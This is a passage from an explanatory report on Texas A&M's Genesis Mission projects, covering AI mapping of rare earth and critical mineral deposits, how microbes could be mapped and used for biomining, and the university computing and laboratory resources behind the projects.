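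Public data of this kind has improved quickly. USGS tripled national coverage of high-resolution geophysical surveys between 2019 and 2023 through its Earth Mapping Resources Initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USGS Earth Mapping Resources Initiative*. USGS and the Texas Bureau of Economic Geology have also paid for detailed mapping and rock sampling in three areas of West Texas that may contain rare earths.

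### How a model combines the data

Geologists call this work mineral prospectivity mapping. Texas A&M has not said which kind of model Perez's team will use, but a system from the research institute SRI International is a good example of a modern one. In *GFM4MPM*, Daruna, Zadorozhnyy and colleagues (2024) divide a map into a grid and give each cell a value from each of 24 layers, such as rock type, gravity and distance to the nearest fault, much as each pixel in a digital photograph has a value for each of three colours.

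Training has two stages. First, the software hides 75% of each patch of the map, and a neural network learns to fill in the gaps. This stage teaches the network how the map's layers normally relate to each other and requires no known deposits. Then a much smaller network learns from known deposits how to turn these patterns into the likelihood of a deposit in each cell. The software repeats this calculation with random parts of the smaller network switched off, and if the answers vary widely, it marks the cell as uncertain.

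The arithmetic is easier to follow in an older method called weights of evidence. Doctors first used it to calculate how much each symptom changed the probability of a disease. According to *Weights of Evidence Method*, geologists adapted it in the late 1980s, replacing symptoms with map layers.

Suppose a region has 10,000 cells, and 20 of them hold known deposits. A cell picked at random has a 0.2% chance of holding one. An area with unusual rock chemistry, a chemical anomaly, covers 500 cells and includes 10 of the deposits. The weight for being inside the anomaly is:

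W⁺ = ln [ P(anomaly | deposit) / P(anomaly | no deposit) ]

Half of the deposit cells are in the anomaly, compared with 490 of the 9,980 other cells, or 4.9%. The ratio is about 10.2, and its natural logarithm is 2.32. The method adds this weight to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + W⁺

The old odds are 20 to 9,980, and their logarithm is −6.21. Adding 2.32 gives −3.89, or odds of 10 to 490, so a cell in the anomaly has a 2% chance of holding a deposit. A similar calculation for cells outside the anomaly gives a weight of −0.64 and a chance of about 0.1%.

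The anomaly has made the search ten times more efficient, but 98% of its cells hold no known deposit, and half of the known deposits are outside it.

### Layers that repeat each other

The method adds a weight for each layer, so more layers should narrow the search further, but adding the weights works only if the layers are conditionally independent. This means that among cells with deposits, and separately among cells without them, being in one anomaly doesn't make a cell more likely to be in another. Leonard, Mihalasky and Peters (2002) treat conditional independence as a separate issue when they use the method to map gold deposits in China.

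Geological layers often break the rule. A soil survey and an airborne radiation survey, for instance, might both detect the same patch of thorium. If a second layer in the example marked the same 500 cells, it would add no information, and the true chance would still be 2%. But the formula would add another 2.32 and give 17%, and a third identical layer would raise that to 68%.

Adding up the probabilities over all the cells can reveal this double counting, because the total should equal the number of known deposits. With the duplicate layer, the total is about 91 instead of 20. Methods that fit all the layers together, including neural networks, can avoid counting the same evidence twice, but they generally need more examples to do so well.

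### Too few known deposits

The 2% estimate is based on only ten deposits in the anomaly. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1.1% to 3.7%, assuming the ten are independent. If several belong to the same cluster of intrusions, the uncertainty is greater.

The known deposits may also be a poor sample of all deposits, because people found the easy ones first. A cell without a recorded deposit may be undrilled, yet the calculation counts it as barren. Daruna and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out the unlabelled cells most similar to known deposits when they choose examples of barren ground.

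Examples can also be scarce. Their study used 77 sites across North America and Australia for one type of lead-zinc deposit, and they kept 10%, about eight, for testing. Perez's team will probably have fewer sites within its region, so it may need to train on rare earth deposits elsewhere and then check that what the model has learned applies in the Southwest.

### Testing too close to home

Neighbouring cells tend to have similar geology, so a model trained on one cell and tested on the next can score well by recognising the area. Both *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) and *Korzhinskii-Net* (2026) warn that ordinary random tests inflate scores for this reason.

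Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MineTRACE*, measured how much the choice of test matters. Their system scores locations in Western Australia for eight metals, none of them rare earths. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a real deposit gets a higher score than a location without one. Guessing would give 0.5. They compared known deposits with random locations, then with sites of other metals, and finally trained the system in the south and tested it in the north:

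| Metal | Random locations | Sites of other metals | Trained in south, tested in north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.917 |
| Gold | 0.925 | 0.820 | 0.730 |
| Copper | 0.861 | 0.629 | 0.576 |
| Manganese | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.257 |
| Average of all eight | 0.919 | 0.810 | 0.684 |

The manganese result in the north is much worse than guessing, so the system must have learned a pattern in the south that was misleading in the north. The system is fairly simple, a weighted average of geological rules, so the problem isn't limited to large neural networks.

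Testing in a distant area can be too strict as well. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) finds that separating test and training areas can severely overestimate a map's errors when the training points are spread randomly over the area being mapped. The test should match how people will use the map. Testing on nearby cells is reasonable if Perez's team wants to find more deposits around Round Top, but if it wants to apply what it learns in Texas to Colorado, it should keep Colorado out of the training data. It could also leave Round Top out of the training data and check whether the model still ranks the mountain highly.

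### CriticalMAAS and other recent evidence

The largest US effort of this kind so far is CriticalMAAS, which USGS ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. USGS usually takes two years to assess one type of deposit in one area. At workshops, AI tools cut this to two and a half days, according to DARPA (2025). The program carried out a dozen pilot assessments, including a national one of rare earths in carbonatites and peralkaline rocks, another group of igneous rocks that can contain them.

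Much of the saving comes from automating data preparation. USGS has a huge number of old maps and reports, and people previously had to copy information from them by hand. *Extracting data from maps* (Goldman, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the maps vary so much that AI has difficulty reading them, but a competition to automate the task led to useful tools. This part of CriticalMAAS may be the most relevant to Perez, whose data is also scattered across many formats.

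The two-and-a-half-day figure measures only speed. Some of the workshops reproduced assessments that USGS had already done, and DARPA says new assessments would still have to pass USGS peer review. SRI's *Can AI help us find valuable minerals?* says USGS geologists are now using its platform for critical mineral assessments, but reports no deposits found with it.

Daruna and colleagues tested SRI's mapping model using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the deposits and raises few false alarms. For one type of lead-zinc deposit, the model scored 80 out of 100 and the weights-of-evidence method scored 51. For the other type, the scores were 75 and 45. When the researchers removed half of the input data, the model's scores hardly changed, but the weights-of-evidence scores fell below 7. This is encouraging for a region with patchy surveys. However, the researchers split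 the deposits at random between training and testing, so the scores may overstate how accurate the model would be in new territory.

Nair, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Mineral Modeling*, built a model to locate ten metals across the contiguous United States. They hid some of the recorded mineral sites and tested whether the model could locate them to within a mile. It recovered 22%, though a mile is a demanding standard on a continental map. Some of its apparent false alarms could be real deposits missing from the records.

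The best test of a model is to check its predictions against deposits found later. Zhang and colleagues checked six gold discoveries that companies announced after the system's data ended. Five were in the highest-scoring 13% of Western Australia, compared with about one expected by chance. But that area covers about 325,000 square kilometres, nearly half the size of Texas. The companies also used geology to choose where to drill, so they may have searched the same kinds of places that the system scores highly.

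### Two other Genesis projects

The Colorado School of Mines leads AGAPEX, a project on copper and critical minerals that overlaps with Perez's region. The team will test its system in Arizona and at La Plata in southwestern Colorado. According to Rusch's *Mines selected for 2 Genesis Mission projects*, the system will go beyond mapping and rank possible next steps, such as a survey or a drill hole, by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. The company exploring La Plata is on the team, so it could act on the advice, and its participation would also meet DOE's company requirement for Phase II.

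In a much narrower project through Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers will investigate why rare earths build up in some weathered granites of the Southeast and not in others. They will study sites in North Carolina with field measurements, laboratory experiments and physics-based AI. According to Syracuse University's *Accelerating the Search for Rare Earth Elements*, they expect scientific findings and a proof of concept within nine months, and the work could begin to guide exploration within several years.

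Perez's project covers a larger area and more varied geology than either of these, so it has more chances to find something unexpected. It will also be harder to validate, since one model may have to recognise several kinds of deposit. The university's descriptions mention only combining datasets, not new fieldwork or drilling. A Phase II project could reasonably add both, perhaps by working with the Colorado team.

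### From a map to a mine

A prospectivity map shows how likely it is that a deposit is present. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) points out that it doesn't usually predict the grade, which is the concentration of metal in the rock. Geologists have to visit a promising area, take samples and then drill.

A deep hole can cost $500,000, and about 90% of exploration programmes don't lead to an economic discovery, according to Rusch. In the example above, the anomaly contains one deposit for every 50 cells. If one hole could test each cell, finding a deposit would cost about $25 million on average, compared with $250 million without the anomaly. Most holes would still be empty, and many deposits turn out to be too small or too poor to mine.

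A model from DOE's National Energy Technology Laboratory drew attention to possible rare earths at the Brook Mine, a coal property in Wyoming. JPT's *Exploring the Unexpected* reports that researchers then needed a 200-foot rock core to help confirm them. The owner later estimated that the site held 1.2 million tons of rare earth oxides. Even then, one of the laboratory's researchers said they did not necessarily know "the economics or the extraction potential".

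Other researchers at Texas A&M have $3.5 million from DOE for a system that would identify critical minerals during drilling, according to JPT's *Texas A&M Researchers To Develop AI-Powered Drilling System*. The system could be a useful follow-up to Perez's maps because geologists would know sooner whether to keep drilling a hole or move on.

After drilling, a company has to estimate the size of the deposit, secure the mineral rights and permits, and show that it can extract the metals and separate them from each other at a profit. The location of the Round Top deposit is already known, but its developer, USA Rare Earth, is still working through these steps. *USA Rare Earth brings forward commercial production plans by two years* reports that the company planned to run five separation circuits in Colorado for 2,000 to 4,000 hours to collect the data for designing a commercial plant.

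The company plans an open-pit mine that would extract 40,000 tonnes of material a day, according to the Texas General Land Office's *Commissioner Buckingham Applauds Trump Administration's $1.6 Billion Investment* (2026). In June 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) signed an award of up to $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion for Round Top and for the company's metal and magnet factories. The targets are early 2027 for finishing the feasibility study and late 2028 for commercial production, according to Engineering News' *Round Top rare earth elements project, US*. A deposit that Perez's team identified in 2027 would be at a much earlier stage of development.

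## AI to map where microbes could help recover minerals

Kung-Hui Chu's project, AIM-BioCM, will also use AI to map critical minerals, but its data will include microbes. Some microbes dissolve minerals and release the metals in them, and mining companies already use this process, called biomining, to extract copper, nickel and gold. Chu's team, which includes Lawrence Berkeley, USGS and three other universities, plans to combine the microbial data with data on water movement and mineral chemistry to help scientists find and recover these minerals.

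The project's focus area, "Geological Finders/Keepers", covered locating metals in soil, water, plants and waste, and predicting how people might recover them. According to the DOE Office of Science, it also called for work that combined microbial genomics with data on water and chemistry, which closely matches Chu's project. Using AI to discover or engineer microbes and proteins that recover metals belonged under "Biological Pathways" instead.

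The three projects that the Department of Energy lists under Biological Pathways all concern metal-binding proteins. The first product of AIM-BioCM should therefore be a map, or the model used to produce one, rather than a new microbe or a quantity of metal. This fits Texas A&M University's description of the goal as "AI-enabled tools for biomining research".

### How bacteria dissolve an ore

Most industrial biomining uses sulphide ores, in which metals are combined with sulphur. The simplest example is pyrite, or fool's gold, which contains only iron and sulphur (FeS₂). Pyrite is worth little, but it often occurs with more valuable sulphides. The process is a cycle:

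1. **Bacteria oxidise dissolved iron.** In acidic water, some bacteria take electrons from iron (Fe²⁺) and pass them to oxygen, which gives the bacteria energy. The iron becomes Fe³⁺:

   4 Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4 H⁺ → 4 Fe³⁺ + 2 H₂O

2. **The oxidised iron breaks down the mineral.** Fe³⁺ takes electrons from the sulphur in the pyrite, and the mineral dissolves:

   FeS₂ + 14 Fe³⁺ + 8 H₂O → 15 Fe²⁺ + 2 SO₄²⁻ + 16 H⁺

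3. **The cycle repeats.** The bacteria turn the Fe²⁺ back into Fe³⁺. If the ore also contains copper or nickel sulphides, the same solution dissolves them, and the mining company extracts the metals from the liquid.

The second equation combines two steps that *Mechanisms of bioleaching* (Jones and Santini, 2023) gives separately. Regenerating the 14 Fe³⁺ ions uses 14 of the 16 hydrogen ions, so each unit of pyrite leaves two hydrogen ions in the water. A tonne of pyrite therefore produces about 0.8 tonnes of sulphuric acid. The acid keeps the process going, but it is also the main environmental risk.

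The bacteria speed up the first reaction by 100,000 to a million times in acidic water, according to *Advances in Bioslurry Remediation of Potentially Toxic Elements (PTEs) in Polluted Soils* (2026). At the lower figure, iron that the bacteria oxidise in a day would take about 270 years to oxidise without them.

Researchers have disagreed about whether bacteria can also oxidise a mineral's sulphur directly. *Bioleaching as a biotechnological tool for metal recovery* (Abraham and Schopf, 2026) describes this as one of two modes, while Jones and Santini consider it unlikely. The evidence favours Jones and Santini. *Progress in bioleaching* (Vera, Schippers and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which only about 10% of the oxygen in the sulphate came from oxygen gas and most came from water, as the second equation predicts.

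If dissolved iron breaks down the mineral, it can flow away from the bacteria and act somewhere else, so a map could include sites where the microbes and the ore are not in exactly the same place.

### What biomining has achieved

Companies usually pile crushed ore on a waterproof pad and trickle an acidic solution through it. Stirred tanks are faster but cost more, so companies tend to use them for valuable metals such as gold.

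Roberto and Schippers (2022) report in the second part of *Progress in bioleaching* that this kind of heap yields about 80% of the copper in 200 days at Zijinshan in China. They give the mine's average ore grade as 0.43% copper, so a tonne of ore at that grade contains 4.3 kg and would yield about 3.4 kg. In Finland, the company Terrafame uses heaps to produce 29,600 tonnes of nickel a year, about 1.2% of the world total, and an estimated 600 tonnes of cobalt. Nickel and cobalt are both on the US list of critical minerals.

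Even so, biomining of copper has declined. It supplied about 16% of Chile's copper in 2010, but many mines there have since moved to other methods. At Carmen de Andacollo, copper output from the leaching plant fell from 58,000 tonnes a year to 1,000. Deeper ore often contains chalcopyrite, a copper mineral that dissolves slowly. Mines short of fresh water have also turned to seawater, whose chloride is toxic to many of the bacteria.

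Because a site needs more than the right microbes to be suitable, a useful map would also have to account for the type of mineral, the saltiness of the water and how long a company could wait.

### Why rare earths are different

Most rare earth minerals are carbonates or phosphates, so they contain no sulphide for Fe³⁺ to oxidise. Other microbes can dissolve them by releasing organic acids, such as citric acid. The acid's hydrogen ions react with the mineral, and the rest of the molecule can attach to the metal and keep it dissolved. Microbes that make these acids generally need sugar or another food, whereas iron-oxidising bacteria get their energy from the ore.

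In *Effect of pre-treatment and direct contact on rare earth element bioleaching*, Amoh and Schroer (2026) tested phosphate-dissolving microbes on tailings (ground-up waste from ore processing) from the former Pea Ridge mine in Missouri. The microbes released more rare earths when the researchers heated the tailings first and let the microbes touch them. Heating reduces one of biomining's usual advantages, its low energy use.

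Dissolving the minerals produces a mixture of many metals, so a company would still have to separate the rare earths. Some bacterial proteins bind rare earths much more strongly than common metals such as calcium. Engineers can fix such a protein to small beads, run the solution over them, and then change the acidity to release the rare earths. Oxalic acid can then turn the dissolved rare earths into a solid. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-based oxalic acid production in Issatchenkia orientalis enables sustainable rare earth recovery*, made the acid with yeast. These methods need more development before companies can use them on an industrial scale with low-grade sources such as mine waste.

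The choice of metal therefore determines which genes Chu's team should look for. Genes for oxidising iron and sulphur are relevant to nickel and cobalt, while genes for making organic acids are more relevant to rare earths. *Microorganisms Accelerate REE Mineralization in Supergene Environments* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reports that microbes also speed up the formation of rare earth deposits near the surface. A model that treated every microbe that interacts with metals as a sign of dissolution would be wrong about those places.

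### Why the three kinds of data belong together

| Data | What it shows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microbial genes | Which reactions the microbes could carry out | Whether the reactions are happening, and how fast |
| Water flow | Where dissolved metal goes, and in how much water | Which metals the water contains |
| Chemistry | Which metals and minerals are present | Whether microbes could release more metal |

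Suppose a stream below an old mine carries 1 milligram of a metal per litre and flows at 10 litres a second. It moves 10 milligrams a second, or about 315 kg a year. A smaller stream with 5 milligrams per litre but a flow of 1 litre a second moves about 158 kg a year. A chemist who compared only concentrations would choose the smaller stream, even though it carries half as much metal.

The value depends on the metal. Roberto and Schippers quote a record copper price of $11,067 a tonne from 2022. At that price, 315 kg of copper a year would be worth about $3,500, which would hardly pay for the equipment to extract it. Recovery might be worthwhile from a stream with a more expensive metal, or from a waste pile that could release much more metal.

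Flow also changes what a chemical measurement means. If water takes 100 days to seep through a pile of mine waste and reactions add 0.01 milligrams of metal to each litre every day, the water comes out with 1 milligram per litre. If the flow doubles and the water takes half as long to pass through, it comes out with 0.5 milligrams per litre but carries the same total amount of metal each day. Without the flow data, the lower concentration could look like a drop in microbial activity.

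### How a model could join them

DOE's focus area asks for "reactive transport models", which calculate how water carries dissolved substances and how they react on the way. For water that flows in one direction, the basic equation is:

∂C/∂t = −v ∂C/∂x + D ∂²C/∂x² + R

C is the concentration of the metal, t is time and x is distance along the flow. The term with v, the speed of the water, describes how the flow carries the metal. The term with D describes how the metal spreads out, and R is the rate at which reactions add metal to the water or remove it.

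The microbes come in through R. A simple version for bacteria that need oxygen is:

R = k × B × O / (K + O)

B is the amount of active bacteria, O is the oxygen concentration, and k is the maximum rate at which each unit of bacteria can release the metal. K is the oxygen concentration at which the bacteria release metal at half that rate. If O is three times K, they release it at 75% of the maximum rate, so more air would help only a little. If O is a tenth of K, they release it at about 9%, and better ventilation could make a large difference.

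A neural network might learn from well-studied sites how genes and water chemistry relate to the unknown values k and B, then estimate them for sites with less data. A second network could learn to approximate the full model, as in the MIT group's work on ion beams, so the team could test many sites quickly. Texas A&M has not published a design, so this is only one plausible approach.

A network trained directly on sites with measured metal release, without the equations, would be easier to build but probably less reliable when conditions changed, for instance if a company added air or acid. Predicting the effect of such changes is the main reason to map biomining potential and not just metal concentrations.

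### Mismatched samples and inactive genes

Researchers seldom collect all three kinds of data at the same place and time. If someone measures the stream's concentration of 1 milligram per litre in a dry August but combines it with a spring flow of 50 litres a second, the calculated load is about 1,577 kg a year, five times the figure in the example. Stream gauges can record flow continuously, so a model could often use the right flow for a given date, but the microbial samples are likely to be much sparser.

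Water samples can also miss important microbes. Roberto and Schippers report that in a million-tonne test at the Yanacocha mine in Peru, some heat-loving bacteria were absent from the solution but abundant in the solid material. A team that relied on stream water could misjudge which microbes live in the rock.

Finding a gene doesn't prove that a microbe is using it. The microbe may be dormant or dead, or conditions may be unsuitable. To check, researchers can look for RNA, the temporary copies that cells make of genes in use. Jones and Santini describe a study that measured both DNA and RNA during bioleaching and showed which members of the community were using their sulphur genes. However, RNA breaks down quickly, and older surveys often recorded only DNA.

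Chu has worked on a similar problem in polluted groundwater. A 2013 paper, *Application of 13C-stable isotope probing to identify RDX-degrading microorganisms in groundwater*, used a heavier form of carbon to identify the microbes that break down the explosive RDX. Researchers add a compound that contains the heavy carbon, and the microbes that consume it build the carbon into their DNA. This makes the DNA denser, so researchers can separate and read it. Many bioleaching bacteria take their carbon from carbon dioxide, so researchers could use carbon dioxide containing heavy carbon to identify the active ones in the same way.

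Better sampling won't fill every gap in the science. Jones and Santini write that for almost all common bioleaching organisms, researchers don't fully know how they oxidise iron. Cornell University has a three-year, $2 million grant for an atlas of microbes that dissolve minerals and the genes involved, according to SynBioBeta. The atlas could help Chu's team interpret the genes it finds, though probably not within the nine months of Phase I.

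### Chu's background and the likely sources of data

Chu has mostly studied how microbes break down pollutants, recently including PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Texas Water Resources Institute's *Meet a scientist* says she also studies biomining, and the Chu Biotechnology Lab calls it an ongoing project. The lab specialises in detecting, tracking and counting microbes, including some that matter for recovering precious metals. Those skills are probably more useful for making a map than experience of running a leaching plant.

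Neither DOE nor Texas A&M has named the project's sites, datasets or target metals, but the partners' resources and locations suggest some possibilities. Lawrence Berkeley runs the Joint Genome Institute, a DOE facility that sequences the DNA of microbes and plants. USGS has long records of stream flow and water chemistry. Two of the universities are in Montana, where old metal mines have left a lot of contaminated water and waste, so the state would be a sensible place for a test.

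The best test would be to take material from places the model ranks high and low and measure how much metal microbes release from each. A heap like the one at Zijinshan would be too slow, because it takes 200 days and DOE's go/no-go review comes after six months. Small laboratory tests can be much quicker. In one that Abraham and Schopf describe, microbes removed 81% of the copper and 76% of the zinc from sewage sludge in 15 days, but solid rock would probably take longer.

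### GEM-AI and microbes as signs of ore

Carnegie Mellon University leads GEM-AI, another Phase I project in the Finders/Keepers group. Its AI agents will combine satellite and aerial images, geological samples and microbial DNA, and estimate how reliable each piece of data is. Carnegie Mellon says Sandia National Laboratories will investigate whether soil microbes can reveal mineral deposits.

Sulphide minerals release metals and sulphur compounds as they weather, so microbes that tolerate metals or feed on sulphur should do better than other microbes there. Biomining research offers some support for this. In *Bioleaching Microbial Community Metabolism and Composition Driven by Copper Sulphide Mineral Type*, Lane, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the type of copper mineral influences which microbes are present and how they live. But those microbes were living on the ore. A deposit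 under many metres of soil would have a weaker influence, and soil microbes also respond to rain, plants and acidity.

False alarms are also likely, because pyrite without any valuable metal can feed the same sulphur-loving microbes as a rich deposit, and so can waste from an old mine. The GEM-AI team could check whether microbial data helps by training its model with and without the data and testing both versions on the same hidden deposits. If soil chemistry alone works just as well, there is little reason to pay for DNA sequencing. AIM-BioCM needs the same comparison.

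Carnegie Mellon has been more specific than Texas A&M about its plans. GEM-AI will start with the Pacific Northwest and the Arizona copper belt, using existing data from government agencies and research institutions. It treats microbes mainly as clues to where a deposit is. Chu's project also considers them as a way to extract the metal, so the team needs to know how water moves. The two teams could usefully share microbial data, especially since a microbe that signals a deposit might also help to dissolve it.

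A third project in the group, led by the University of Southern California, will study microbes and critical minerals in geothermal systems, which are hot underground areas with quite different microbes.

### Environmental benefits and risks

Chu hopes the project will advance "more sustainable approaches to resource development". Supporters of biomining generally argue that it uses less energy than smelting and produces fewer toxic gases, as Abraham and Schopf write. Roberto and Schippers add that the available data suggest lower carbon emissions, though Roberto works for Newmont, a mining company that has used the technology.

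The other argument is that microbes can extract metal from existing mine waste. Some old waste contains more metal than the ore mines now process. Reusing it avoids digging a new pit and could remove some of the pollution. The University of Queensland's *Recovering critical minerals with 'super fungi'* (2026) describes fungi that researchers are developing to capture rare earths and detoxify mine waste at the same time.

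These benefits depend on containing the liquid. The reactions that dissolve ore in a heap also produce acid mine drainage, the acidic water that runs out of many old mines and often carries toxic metals such as arsenic, cadmium and lead. The solution at Zijinshan has a pH of 0.8 to 1.0, which makes it about a million times as acidic as pure water. Companies often put two waterproof liners under a heap to catch the liquid. If they leach the ore underground instead, they avoid digging it up but have no liner beneath it, so they need to know where the groundwater flows.

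AIM-BioCM poses little of this risk itself, since collecting samples and building a model produce hardly any acid. Its water data could help people rule out sites where a leak would reach a river or well. But a map that ranked sites only by how easily microbes release metal could put the most polluting sites at the top.

Recovering metal from existing acid drainage is safer than leaching new rock. Selling the metal could also help pay for treating the water, but treatment would still be needed because removing the cobalt or rare earths leaves most of the acid, iron and sulphate behind.

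## What the university brings and what it receives

A Phase I award of at most $750,000 leaves little for equipment, so the four teams will depend heavily on what Texas A&M and its partners already have. The university publicised several large facilities in the summer of 2026, but only two of the five below are known to be involved in the projects.

| Resource | Connection with the four projects |
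|---|---|
| Cyclotron Institute | Leads Karthein's project and hosts his laboratory |
| Generative AI for Science and Engineering (GAISE) Lab | Supported the early work behind SHIELD |
| VISION, the university's supercomputer | Appears in the announcement, but not as part of any project |
| IGNITE, a planned AI computing platform | No stated connection |
| Nuclear Engineering and Science Center | Its photograph appears beside the passage on SHIELD, but it has no stated role |

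### The VISION supercomputer

Texas A&M University mentioned "the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer" at the end of its announcement. This is VISION, a $45 million machine on the College Station campus. It has 760 Nvidia H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), according to the Texas A&M University System's *Texas A&M System Home to Nation's Fastest University Supercomputer* (2026). GPUs suit AI because they do many calculations at once.

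The claim comes from TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers, which ranked VISION 66th in June 2026. The list's test, Linpack, measures how quickly a computer solves a huge set of linear equations. VISION reached 34.82 petaflops, or about 35 million billion calculations a second. It ranked 24 places ahead of the next university-operated machine in the US, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026).

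VISION held first place among American universities for less than five months. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, reports that the University of Texas at Austin's Horizon ranks 24th on the November list with 132 petaflops, nearly four times VISION's speed. Yarbrough writes that UT Austin "continues" to have the fastest academic supercomputer, which conflicts with Texas A&M's claim in June unless the two universities define "academic" differently. A day after UT Austin's news, Stevens (2026), in *Molecular discovery speeds up at Texas A&M supercomputing*, still called VISION the most powerful university supercomputer in the country, based on the June list.

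Linpack is also only a rough guide to how useful a machine is for AI, because it uses 64-bit numbers, while AI models can usually use less precise ones, which GPUs process much faster. Horizon's GPUs peak at 140 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 20,000 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.

The university's descriptions of the four projects don't mention VISION. All four leaders could probably apply to use it, since it is meant for the whole Texas A&M University System, including state agencies such as TEES. In June, though, the System said VISION was still moving from testing towards wider availability.

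The early work on VISION was in a different field, drug discovery. A team used it to check over 10 million compounds in roughly a week, according to the Texas A&M University System. In a conference interview that Stevens reported, Vince Kellen, the system's chief information officer, said that much of the work on its new computers would involve molecules, and that research that once took five months now takes a week. Materials engineering and fluid dynamics are next.

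### How much computing the projects might need

Rough arithmetic suggests that Perez, at least, doesn't need a supercomputer for the mapping itself. Texas, Colorado, New Mexico and Arizona cover about 1.6 million square kilometres. Dividing them into one-kilometre cells with 24 layers of data, as in SRI's model, would produce about 38 million numbers, or around 150 megabytes. With 100-metre cells, the map would take up about 15 gigabytes, and one of VISION's GPUs has 141 gigabytes of memory. The original satellite images would take far more space, but the shortage of known deposits is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

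How much computing Karthein needs depends on how detailed the simulations are. The MIT group's 65,000 beamline simulations, at ten seconds each, would take about a week on one processor. The simulations for the CREMA apparatus took 20 minutes each, and running 65,000 of those one after another would take two and a half years. A thousand processors could finish them in less than a day, so a large computer would be very useful for simulations that detailed.

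SHIELD would need computing power mainly for language models. An open model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes in a compact format. Each group of eight GPUs in VISION has over 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so one group could run such a model. Training the model further would take considerably more memory. VISION could help with SHIELD's development, but Liu's team still has to show that SHIELD works on a company's own computers.

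Chu's computing needs are harder to estimate, because they depend on how many sites the team models and in how much detail.

None of the teams could buy this kind of equipment with its award. VISION cost about $59,000 per GPU, including storage and networking, so $750,000 would pay for the equivalent of about 13 of its 760 GPUs. Access to shared machines could therefore be worth a lot to a small project, even if it needs only a tiny part of them.

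### IGNITE and the older machines

TEES, which runs Chu's and Liu's projects, is also getting its own computing platform, IGNITE. On 24 July, two days after DOE named the winning projects, Texas A&M Engineering (2026) announced that Dell would build IGNITE with money from the State of Texas. It will use AMD GPUs in a commercial data centre in Dallas.

IGNITE's security could make it a good match for SHIELD. Researchers on projects with different security requirements will share the machines under a "zero trust" system, which keeps checking who may use what instead of trusting everyone inside the network. A team with confidential reactor designs needs such protection. However, Texas A&M Engineering did not mention SHIELD or the Genesis Mission. In mid-November, Stevens reported that the platform was still on the way, so it may arrive too late for the nine months of Phase I.

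Texas A&M also has several older systems, including FASTER, Grace, ACES and Launch. They get less publicity than VISION but may be enough for a first test.

### The Cyclotron Institute

Texas A&M's Cyclotron Institute has two cyclotrons, the K150 and the K500, which supply beams of protons and heavier ions. A cyclotron is a particle accelerator that uses a magnet to bend the path of ions into a spiral and an alternating voltage to speed them up on each turn. DOE and the State of Texas have jointly supported the institute since long before the Genesis Mission.

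The institute has the clearest role of any university facility. Texas A&M says the institute will lead Karthein's project, and Karthein and Dan Melconian are both members. Karthein's laboratory there was still setting up its experimental beamline in July.

The accelerators may matter little at first, because the team can test its digital twin on the ion trap with stable ions, which don't have to come from a cyclotron. The accelerators would become more important in Phase II, when Melconian's planned separator could supply rare isotopes for the experiments.

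The university had invested in this research before DOE selected it. Karthein told Texas A&M that the job's attractions included the on-campus accelerators, large modern laboratories and a competitive start-up package, the money a university gives a new professor to equip a laboratory. Karthein also brought relevant software experience. As a graduate student at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Karthein wrote the first Python program for Bayesian analysis at the ISOLTRAP mass spectrometer, where physicists had previously used Excel spreadsheets.

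Grigory Rogachev, a member of the institute and head of the physics department, is a co-principal investigator on another Genesis project, led by Florida State University. The researchers will use AI to extract the properties of nuclei from data on nuclear reactions, and will investigate whether quantum computers can represent nuclei more efficiently than ordinary computers can. Texas A&M researchers therefore have roles in at least five Genesis projects and lead four of them.

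### The data science lab behind SHIELD

The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science supports research across departments. In 2025 it chose the GAISE Lab as a "thematic lab" after reviewing 15 proposals, according to Liu, who directs the lab. Shuiwang Ji, SHIELD's co-principal investigator, is one of the lab's three co-directors. The other two, Raymundo Arróyave and Xiaofeng Qian, are materials scientists.

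The lab received seed funding, a small amount of money to develop an idea until it can compete for a larger grant. It planned two pilot projects. One would develop AI models to predict the properties of materials. The other, which is very similar to SHIELD, would use language models in nuclear technology, including for licensing.

The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science calls the lab "instrumental in securing" the Genesis award because it provided the resources and platform to develop the initial ideas. The institute has an interest in crediting its own lab, but the timing is consistent with its account. Liu announced the lab in December 2025, about four and a half months before the deadline for Phase I applications. The lab also supported Zaid Abulawi, the lead author on AutoSAM, with a fellowship.

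Liu's group already had work to build on in December. AutoFLUKA dates from 2024, and Abulawi and Zavier Ndum Ndum had worked at Argonne in the summer of 2025. The seed funding probably helped the group turn this work into a competitive proposal.

SHIELD may also benefit from another DOE project that the group has joined. North Carolina State University leads this $1 million effort to estimate the uncertainty in simulations of sodium-cooled fast reactors, especially where few measurements exist to check them against. An engineer reviewing a safety analysis from SHIELD would need such an estimate, because a correctly prepared simulation can still be inaccurate. The NRC and the reactor developer TerraPower provide technical advisers for the project.

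The case for counting the Nuclear Engineering and Science Center among SHIELD's resources is much weaker. The system will work with simulations and documents, so it may not need the centre's facilities.

### What DOE offers in return

DOE promised award holders access to the Genesis Mission platform as well as money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists the main benefits:

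- **Agent frameworks.** These are software kits for building AI agents. They typically handle routine work such as passing instructions to a simulation program and recording the result. SHIELD and Karthein's assistant both use agents.
- **AI models and software from companies.** Teams could use these without negotiating their own contracts. Perez's team might use one to read old geological reports, for instance.
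- **Supercomputer time.** This would be on machines at the national laboratories and partner facilities.

SHIELD is meant to run on open models, so the commercial ones would be less useful to it. But the team could test both on public documents to measure how much accuracy a company would lose by keeping everything in-house.

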